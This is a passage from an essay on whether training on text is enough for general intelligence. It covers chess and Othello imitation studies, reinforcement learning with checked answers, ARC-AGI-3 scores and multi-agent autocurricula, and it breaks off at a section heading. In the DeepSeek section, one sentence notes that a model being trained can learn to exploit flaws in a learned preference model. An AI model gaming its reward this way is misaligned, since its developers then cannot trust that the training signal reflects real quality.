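It was less clear how general this ability was. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports that the model answered about 80% of three-digit additions correctly. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 such problems and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. It often made mistakes that schoolchildren make, such as failing to carry a one. But it answered only about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones correctly, so it had not fully learned the general method.

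The results depended heavily on the prompt. A base model continues a document, and if the document looks like the work of a confused student, a wrong answer may be the best prediction. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical forum post from 2022, GPT-3 answered "four" when asked how many eyes a horse has, but with careful prompting it could recognise nonsense questions. A success therefore shows that the model has an ability, but the model may also fail at something it can do because nobody has found the right prompt.

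OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contains a more direct test of whether pre-training supplied the ability. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a range of school and professional exams to both the base model and the version tuned with human feedback. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned one 74.0%. Tuning made GPT-4 much easier to use but barely improved its scores on these exams. OpenAI did not disclose what the pre-training data contained, so this is good evidence that a model can learn the ability through prediction, and slightly weaker evidence that it can do so from text alone.

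### Whether an imitator can surpass its sources

A model with the lowest possible loss reproduces human writing with all its mistakes, so it seems that training on text can't make a model more capable than the people who wrote it. Chess is convenient for testing this because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models weren't given the board positions or the rules.

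The first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time instead of choosing each move in proportion to its probability. Suppose that players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of twenty different mistakes, each 3% of the time. A model that copies them faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks their most common move finds it every time, because the players' mistakes are split among so many moves that no single mistake is as common as the best move.

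Voting does not help when many players make the same mistake. If 45% of them fall into a trap and 40% see the best move, the low-temperature model falls into the trap every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in those games, and think the model fell short because stronger players play more alike. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert, since their model only removes errors.

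This looks like a real ceiling on imitation, at least for models of that size, but it is higher than the objection implies. Zhang and colleagues also proved, for an idealised case, that a model trained on several experts can beat all of them if each is good at something different. A reader who combined the knowledge of every chemist, lawyer and plumber on the web would have broader knowledge than any of them. If general intelligence means matching a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, then good imitation is enough, but the ceiling matters if scaling on text is expected to produce new science.

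### Whether networks only interpolate

New science requires rules that hold beyond the cases used to infer them. Galileo found that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not its weight, which also holds for pendulums nobody has built yet. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that neural networks can't find such rules because they interpolate, filling in the gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on points from the curve y = x² matches the curve between those points but diverges from it outside their range. According to the post, a GPT probably couldn't read about pendulums, come up with a rule like Galileo's and apply it consistently. The post cites GPT-3's score of only 35% on conceptual physics questions at about high-school level, where guessing would give 25%.

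One commenter replied that the claim is false if taken literally, because there are far too many possible texts for any training set to surround a new one with close neighbours. The network might instead interpolate in an internal space where it has arranged its inputs by meaning, but then it is hard to say what interpolation rules out. Two stories with no words in common could be neighbours in such a space because they have the same plot.

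Not all of the post's examples have held up. Its physics scores were out of date within about a year, when GPT-4 scored four out of five on an American exam in introductory college physics. Another example was Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon had trained small image-processing networks to predict the game, using more than a million examples. The networks were large enough in principle to carry out the rule exactly, but the smallest could not learn to predict even two steps ahead. In 2024 Jaime Berkovich and Markus Buehler trained a transformer, LifeGPT, that predicted the next grid almost perfectly. The original result was also weak evidence against scaling, because Springer and Kenyon's networks did better when they had many more parameters than the rule needed.

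The parabola example still fairly describes a plain network that maps one number to another. A language model can avoid the problem by writing down "y = x²" and calculating from the formula. The pendulum example is a poor test of a language model because physics textbooks state Galileo's rule, so a model can repeat it without having discovered it.

These examples reflect a more general argument in the post, that training will rarely find the function that actually produced the data because endlessly many functions fit any data set equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of good fits the Rashomon effect. But most functions that fit a training set would fail on new examples, and trained networks usually don't, so something must steer them towards simpler solutions. Commenters suggested that weight decay and the training procedure itself do this. The post's author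 partly conceded and struck out part of the passage.

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse compares language models to random forests. A random forest is an older kind of program that combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which works through a series of yes-or-no questions. An enormous forest trained on all of GPT-3's text would probably write impressively, and it would keep improving with more data, but Skalse thinks few people would expect it to become generally intelligent. He suggests looking at a language model in the same way, as a vast collection of simple heuristics that together produce human-like text. He is not convinced of this himself, but he wants the case for doubt to have a fair hearing.

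A critic replied that he found it quite plausible that a large enough forest would become intelligent, and asked why a massive collection of heuristics shouldn't amount to intelligence. He did think forests were less promising than neural networks, because if they generalised as well, people would probably be using them. His reply seems right. The comparison is persuasive because we expect forests to cope badly with unfamiliar cases, but whether large transformers share that weakness is what's in dispute. But Skalse is still right that two systems can have the same loss on familiar text and differ greatly in how they handle something new, so we can't tell from the loss alone which kind of system we have.

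### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Researchers have therefore looked for the general solution inside the network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on lists of moves, such as "A4", from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over the discs they trap. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. The version that later researchers studied most was trained on random legal moves, so it could not learn strategy from them.

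A network that predicts moves in Othello might do so by keeping track of the board. To test this, researchers trained probes, very simple programs that try to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes succeeded, and when researchers altered this internal board, the network's choice of moves changed to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the simplest kind of probe works if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

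Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based on the idea that a network that has learned how a world works should use that knowledge when it learns something new about that world. They invented simple tasks whose right answers depended only on the Othello board, gave a trained network 100 examples of each, and checked whether it treated two different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70, and one that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71.

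Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks track just enough of the board to predict the next move. When they asked a trained network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The two sets of findings are compatible, because probes show that information about the board is present in the network, and Vafa's test shows that the network does not rely on it when learning a new task.

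Their experiment on planets resembles the pendulum question, except that the model had no textbooks to copy from. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and asked it to supply the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula that best described the transformer's answers was nonsense, and it was different for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance.

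In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the problem was how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. It didn't learn this well enough to work out distances, which are needed to find Newton's law. Liu's group gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training. Using probes, they could then recover the measurements of the planet's elliptical orbit from inside the network almost perfectly.

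The network had learned Kepler's description of the orbits' shape, but not Newton's explanation of it. It learned Newton's explanation only when it was restricted to the last two positions, and probes could then read the force almost exactly. When it could see a hundred positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, which predicted the orbit better. In this case, lower loss went with shallower understanding, the opposite of what the argument from prediction leads one to expect.

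An ellipse is still a good model of one planet circling one star. It would fail for a comet passing close to Jupiter, and a training set with many such cases would favour Newton's law. Defenders of the sufficiency claim can argue that text contains many comparably hard cases, since it describes the same world from so many angles that no narrow trick works for all of it. That is a reasonable hope, but these experiments do not support it. The transformer succeeded because researchers who already knew which law they were looking for changed its design. More data helped it learn where the intervals lay, with diminishing returns, and enlarging its internal representation of each token hardly helped. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so it is unclear whether their network would pass Vafa's test of learning something new.

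### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the problem is the text itself, because people learn most of what they know about the world by seeing and handling things and rarely write it down. An example is that a cup slides if you push it near the base and tips over if you push it near the rim. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as all the text used to train the largest language models of the time.

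The comparison of bytes is not very convincing. What we see at one moment is nearly the same as what we saw a moment before, so most of those bytes add no new information, and people who are blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else. But blind people still touch things, move around and act on the world, and this is the stronger part of the objection. Someone who can push a cup finds out what makes it fall, while a reader has to rely on what other people have written about pushing it. For much of science, people have described what they did and saw in great detail, and a model can learn from their reports. But people have written little about the everyday physics that every author takes for granted.

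LeCun supports learning by prediction. He once compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels or rewards, mostly by prediction, is the cake itself, and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. Gwern borrowed the image to say that with GPT-3 the cake was finally rising. LeCun wants machines to predict what they will see and what will follow from their own actions. His objection therefore applies only to the narrow claim about text, not to the broader view that large networks can learn almost anything from varied enough experience.

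LeCun also argues that errors accumulate in models that write one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, only 0.7% of 500-token answers will be right. When Liu and colleagues trained their transformer on exact planetary coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. When they trained it on slightly wrong coordinates, its predictions stayed close to the true orbit. LeCun's calculation holds only for a model that can't recover from its mistakes, and a language model can sometimes notice and correct errors in what it has written.

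### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If removing the last bits of loss requires the deepest understanding, new abilities might appear abruptly as the loss falls. Something like this happened with OpenAI's GPT-3. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got them all right. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such examples and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This encouraged advocates of scaling and alarmed people worried about safety, because a model's failures were little help in predicting what its successor could do.

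Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will score 11%. At 90% it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore produce a score that stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's group measured how far GPT's arithmetic answers were from the correct ones, rather than whether they matched exactly, the sudden jumps disappeared. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount that the group could also produce jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable measure.

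A commenter on *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* compares this to crossing a bridge on which one false step means a fall. Progress is gradual when measured by how far the walker gets, but sudden when measured by whether the walker reaches the other side. Both measurements are accurate, but many tasks require complete success, since a single wrong step invalidates a proof, for example. Schaeffer's result somewhat favors the sufficiency claim, because it suggests that careful measurement could detect a developing ability before it becomes useful. It does not show that large models lack the abilities in question.

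Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, philosophers of science, think the dispute exposes a deeper problem. The claim that loss falls with computing power can be tested, because the next model's loss could differ from the predicted value, but the claim that new abilities will emerge as loss falls can't be tested unless someone says which abilities will appear or when. It is also unclear how to tell whether a model has gained an ability. Journalists have reported an IQ of about 150 for GPT-4, but an IQ test measures intelligence in people because those who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. Language models' scores aren't correlated in this way, so GPT-4's score doesn't mean what it would mean for a person.

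Advocates of scaling can avoid the first problem by stating their predictions in advance, and some have. In 2020 Gwern guessed from the curves that models of about 10 trillion parameters would solve WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how many of a set of programming problems it would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was close. Either forecast could have failed, but both concern a single test on which smaller models were already making progress. Nobody has drawn such a curve for general intelligence or named the loss at which it should appear.

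## What training on tasks without opponents added

While the loss of OpenAI's base models stayed flat, much of the company's progress must have come from something other than better text prediction. The most likely source is feedback from practice on problems with checkable answers. If such practice can supply whatever text leaves out, then scaling on text alone is not enough for general intelligence, and competition between agents is not needed.

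### How a model learns from checked answers

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Companies rarely publish the details for their best models, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did it. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books.

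For each question, the model writes 16 answers, setting out its reasoning before each result. A program then compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on a set of tests. Leaving aside a bonus for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The effect of an answer on the model depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

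advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, roughly in proportion to these advantages. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

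Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, during which it produced about 5.3 million answers. They gave it no worked solutions to copy at this stage. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7%, far above the average human competitor, when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question.

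The model's answers also became much longer. It began to check its work and to try another approach when something looked wrong, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. Guo and colleagues suggest that human solutions are a poor guide because they often leave out this reflection and checking. On this view, practice helps because people seldom write down how they recover from mistakes. A textbook, for example, prints the finished proof without the failed attempts.

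The necessity claim is about competition in which each agent has to anticipate what the others will do. The 16 answers could be said to compete, since each is judged against the others, but producing one doesn't require predicting the rest.

The method depends on a reliable checker. No program can reliably score an essay, so for such tasks DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in those predictions, so DeepSeek used them only for the last 400 steps of the final stage. The version trained on checkable problems alone scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. After further stages, which included example conversations and learned preferences, the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on that test, while its AIME score barely changed, at 79.8%.

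### Whether practice creates ability or draws it out

DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. Its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems.

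Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The following invented example has two problems.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
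| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the score on a single attempt (pass@1), but the model can no longer solve B at all, a loss that pass@1 alone doesn't show.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 steps, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a similar comparison on the AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself.

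A model can get some answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Of the six AIME problems they could judge, five had at least one sound solution. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

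A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. In this case, training on text expanded what the model could do, while reinforcement learning did not. However, the text came from R1, which had itself learned by reinforcement.

Yue and colleagues blame the enormous number of possible texts. A program learning Go from scratch can find good moves by chance, but random strings of tokens would almost never form a proof. A language model therefore has to search close to what pre-training taught it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports Davis and Recht's formal version of this argument, in which no method of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a right answer.

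Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that such experiments stop too early and cover too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had, but it gained less where the original was already strong. The original had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, so the result shows that longer practice can add ability, but not that it can do so from pre-training alone.

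Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think the falling pass@256 hides real gains. In their experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each question. If even one is right, the model's chance of success is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include another correct answer. More training on that question cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike, so that it fails to solve other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

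They then trained only on questions for which all eight answers were wrong. A model trained with DeepSeek's formula would learn nothing from these, so they used a rule that made wrong answers less probable without needing a right one to reward. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, but that is only three more of the test's 30 problems. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

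Even a solution that never appears in 256 attempts isn't necessarily new. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 256 of them 77% of the time. Since a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, the difference between learning a new ability and drawing out an existing one is a matter of degree. A rare enough ability is useless to anyone who can't make enough attempts.

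The distinction between learning new kinds of steps and doing old ones more reliably matters even less for long problems. If practice raises a model's accuracy on each of 50 steps from 70% to 95%, its chance of getting them all right rises from one in 56 million to about one in 13. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the gains from RLVR this way. The model doesn't have to learn a new kind of step, because doing the old ones more reliably lets it solve problems it almost never could before.

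The best-controlled evidence comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained tiny models from scratch, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered, which was arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. Practice on problems of similar length raised pass@1 for familiar problems but never pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for practice on them to have the same benefit.

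Another experiment varied how often pre-training included simple problems in a second setting, for example a school when the model had learned arithmetic through problems about zoo animals. Later practice failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, but succeeded at 1%, even for the longest problems. Task feedback thus taught the model to combine skills into longer chains, but the model had to learn those skills in pre-training.

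This probably explains much of the disagreement, since ordinary mathematics tests resemble problems that are common on the web, while ProRL's puzzles do not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering problems so that solving each one helps the model solve a slightly harder one. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes what a model writes without changing its internal representations of arithmetic errors. That favours the view that practice brings out ability the model already has, at least in arithmetic.

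If most of the ability is already in the base model, then text supplied it, which makes the claim that text alone is sufficient look stronger. But the base model produces one right answer among many wrong ones and usually cannot identify it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a checker are most useful on hard problems the model occasionally solves. The checker is then part of what solves the problem, and it does not come from text prediction.

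### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Mathematics is easy to practise because the answers can be checked and the web is full of examples. Coping with rules it has never seen is a harder test for a system. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, the third edition of his puzzles. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game.

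The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.50% at the release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Within six months, the original scores were too out of date to show that such systems cannot learn by exploring.

The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The two scores differ because they come from different harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a model that controls how it is called. This code builds the prompts, passes on the model's actions and keeps track of what has happened so far. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The 99.9%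 comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can see while it works. The gap between the two Astra scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long game. It doesn't show progress over time, and the 99.9% can't fairly be compared with Claude's 30.16%.

This is the strongest evidence so far that systems built on text prediction can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. The evidence is weaker if companies trained their models on many similar games, because a model could then have become skilled at this kind of test without learning more efficiently in general. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test, but the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

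The result settles neither claim, because Astra's training went well beyond text and may have included self-play, and few would accept one set of games as proof of general intelligence. DeepSeek-R1 is a much clearer case because its training method is public and involves no opponents. Its ability is narrower, but it shows that a model can become much better at reasoning without rivals.

### Whether the present recipe is enough

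Advocates of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Its main point, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, is that general methods with a great deal of computing power usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking. But Sutton himself criticises language models. They use enormous computing power, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text, and his essay warned against relying on human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that a model trained to predict what people will say has no real goal, and that it gets no feedback from the world on whether it was right.

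Reinforcement learning on checkable problems answers part of that objection, because the model now has a goal and gets feedback on whether it reached it. Sutton wants agents to learn this way throughout their lives. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, predict that agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and observations. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, could take its reward from the person's heart rate and sleep. They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Neither example needs an opponent, unlike AlphaGo, which learned by playing itself.

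Ilya Sutskever, who helped establish scaling, thinks it is no longer the main source of progress. Transformer quotes him as saying "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. In another interview with Patel, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while a classmate does nearly as well after 100 hours. He expects the classmate to have the better career. This is a criticism of training on ever more tasks, and it is similar to Chollet's point that skill gained through practice is not intelligence.

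The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that scaling would not produce AGI. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that there is probably another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus takes this as evidence that insiders are losing faith. But someone can expect a better architecture and still believe that the current one would reach AGI more slowly. Marcus's list of prominent doubters shows that confidence in pure scaling has fallen, but it is little evidence about training that combines text with practice, which the companies now use.

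More optimistic researchers think the main ingredients already exist. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task with a reliable checker, given hard enough questions and enough computing power. Larsen and colleagues go further and think today's base models might need only the right further training. Both views depend on how much valuable work can be checked, or on whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. DeepSeek's uneven scores are a reason for doubt, although its model is from early 2025.

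Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if the recipe is not enough, its replacement may arrive soon. It estimates the wait for the next breakthrough from the time since the last one, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If T years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T/(T + t). Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 25% chance of an equally important breakthrough within three years and a 50% chance within nine. These estimates deserve little trust because they rest on only a handful of breakthroughs. The blog argues more persuasively that companies could scale up a new method much faster than they scaled up transformers, because they have already built huge computing centres.

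### Learning after release

Sutton's complaint still applies after training ends. Companies normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model does not get better at a job by doing it. If a client likes reports written a certain way, an employee can remember that next month, but with a model someone has to put it in the prompt again. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

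People also learn from much less experience. A writer for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours before taking a driving test in Florida, whereas the self-driving taxi company Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But those years also count as learning by acting, which a language model has not done.

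A model with frozen parameters can still adapt. In-context learning lets it do so within a conversation, and a harness can save notes and retrieve the relevant ones later. Van Duijn and colleagues see a growing role for this kind of learning during use. The ARC games show that it can work, since a model with frozen parameters has to discover each game's rules during play. But an hour of play is much shorter than a year in a job, and notes preserve only what the model can put into words. A company could instead retrain the model on each day's events, but new training can damage what a network learned earlier.

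This gap is evidence against the idea that a finished text predictor is already a complete intelligence. It does not support the claim that competition is necessary, because an agent could learn on the job from clients, instruments and its own mistakes without competing with anyone.

### More tasks or more worlds

If models trained on text also need practice to become general, developers have to decide what they should practise. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more tasks within the same environment will not make an agent general. They define an environment as a set of rules that fixes which actions are available, what those actions do, what the agent can observe and what feedback it receives.

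Developers training an agent to use an online shop can record more attempts at buying shoes, or they can set new goals, such as returning the shoes or finding a cheaper pair. Neither changes how the shop works. They create a new environment only if they do change that, for instance by replacing the shop's buttons with typed commands or by making prices rise whenever the agent hesitates. Zhang, Kong and colleagues propose a strict test, under which two shops count as the same environment if nothing the agent could do would reveal a difference between them, however much their code differs.

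Training in one shop rewards whatever works there. Suppose one agent succeeds 95% of the time in the shop where it trained and 20% of the time in nine others, for an average of 27.5%. A second agent succeeds 80% of the time in the same training shop and 75% of the time in the others, for an average of 75.5%. Training only in that shop would favour the first agent, even though it generalises worse. Training across many environments rewards noticing that the rules have changed and working out the new ones, which the ARC games also require.

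Zhang, Kong and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment to test it. They concede to critics that an agent that will only work in one shop may gain more from new tasks there, that a few carefully designed environments may be more useful than thousands of sloppy ones, and that artificial worlds can teach habits that fail in real ones. The experiment with zoo animals and schools gives the argument some indirect support, since practice transferred only when the model had already been exposed to the new setting. But in that case, a little pre-training text provided enough variety.

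Someone also has to make all these environments. A program can generate them from a list of rules, which keeps the feedback reliable but may leave the worlds fairly similar. A neural network that simulates worlds from written descriptions can offer more variety, but their consistency is harder to check. Other agents also add variety, because an environment changes whenever a rival finds a new way to win.

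## Why competition might force agents to model each other

An agent that trains alone can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on the 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, and the game becomes one that has occupied people for thousands of years.

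When two agents compete, every improvement by one creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind call such a sequence of problems an autocurriculum, because the learners generate it themselves rather than an engineer designing it. They hoped it would spare researchers from having to design ever more environments by hand, which they compare to designing video games. OpenAI adopted the term for its hide-and-seek experiments in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

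An agent in such a contest has to learn both what to attempt and how to do it. If it competes for fruit, it may settle on guarding a tree, and must then learn which movements keep the others away. If its rivals start arriving in pairs, guarding no longer works and it has to try something else. The agent doesn't have to be curious to try new behavior, because it does whatever seems best and its rivals keep changing what that is. This can push it out of a mediocre routine it would otherwise never leave.

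Leibo and colleagues do not claim that competition is necessary. They accept that engineers could make a solitary agent more intelligent by giving it more environments and more varied ones, and object mainly to the work involved. They also say that autocurricula will "perhaps not" produce enough variety.

### From gathering food to general intelligence

The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed the idea in several forum posts in 2020. He imagines a group of agents in a large simulated world, each rewarded for the food it gathers. To get more food, they might invent ways to communicate, form coalitions or work out theories of their world's physics. The reward depends only on the food, but researchers would care much more about these skills. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo sees a "reasonably high probability" that developers will train AGI among other agents.

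The argument that competition leads to general intelligence has four premises:

1. Rivals that learn keep the difficulty of a task matched to an agent's ability.
2. When resources are scarce, an agent's reward depends on what the others do.
3. The best way to predict a rival that reasons is to model its reasoning.
4. Skill at modelling rivals carries over to other problems.

Even if all four are true, they show only that competition can produce general intelligence, not that competition is necessary. Ngo doesn't say that nothing else can produce it, and he notes that a complex environment could challenge a single agent in much the same way as rivals would.

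### Whether rivals supply the right problems

Self-play matches difficulty to ability almost automatically, because a copy of the agent is neither too strong nor too weak and learns to exploit the agent's mistakes. TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon, learned through self-play. But this balance depends on how engineers pair the players. A beginner that competes with an expert for food may get nothing every time, and then it learns as little as DeepSeek's model did from questions it always got wrong.

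The problems can also repeat. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock teaches the opponent to play paper, which makes scissors the best reply, and then rock again. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". The same cycling can happen in more complex games if an agent forgets how to beat a strategy that its opponents have dropped. Successful self-play programs therefore usually train against many varied earlier versions of themselves.

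Leibo and colleagues expect players of games with few strategies to approach an equilibrium, where new problems stop appearing. Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play seems to keep finding new ones. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts play, then abandoned some for other variations. Rivals can thus supply well-matched problems for a long time, at least if they are paired carefully and the game has many strategies. Researchers can also match difficulty without an opponent, for instance by giving a model arithmetic problems slightly longer than those it has mastered.

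The premise about scarcity is easier to check. Suppose that one patch of ground has 12 berries and another has 8, and that agents at the same patch share its berries equally. A lone agent should always go to the larger patch. With one rival, its best choice depends on where the rival goes. The agent gets 12 berries at the larger patch if the rival goes elsewhere, but only 6 if the rival comes too, so in that case it should take the 8 at the smaller patch.

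Competition doesn't always require an agent to model its rival. If the rival moves first and in plain view, the agent only has to observe the move. If both see the same berries and run for them, the faster one wins. With a thousand agents, the outcome depends on the share of the crowd at each patch rather than on any single rival, so an agent can treat the crowd as part of its environment.

Leibo and colleagues discuss a training method that keeps resources scarce by making successful groups of agents grow. As a group grows, more agents compete for the same food, which disrupts the strategies they had settled into. The agents then have to improve, but they might do so by running faster rather than by modeling each other.

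### When it pays to model a rival

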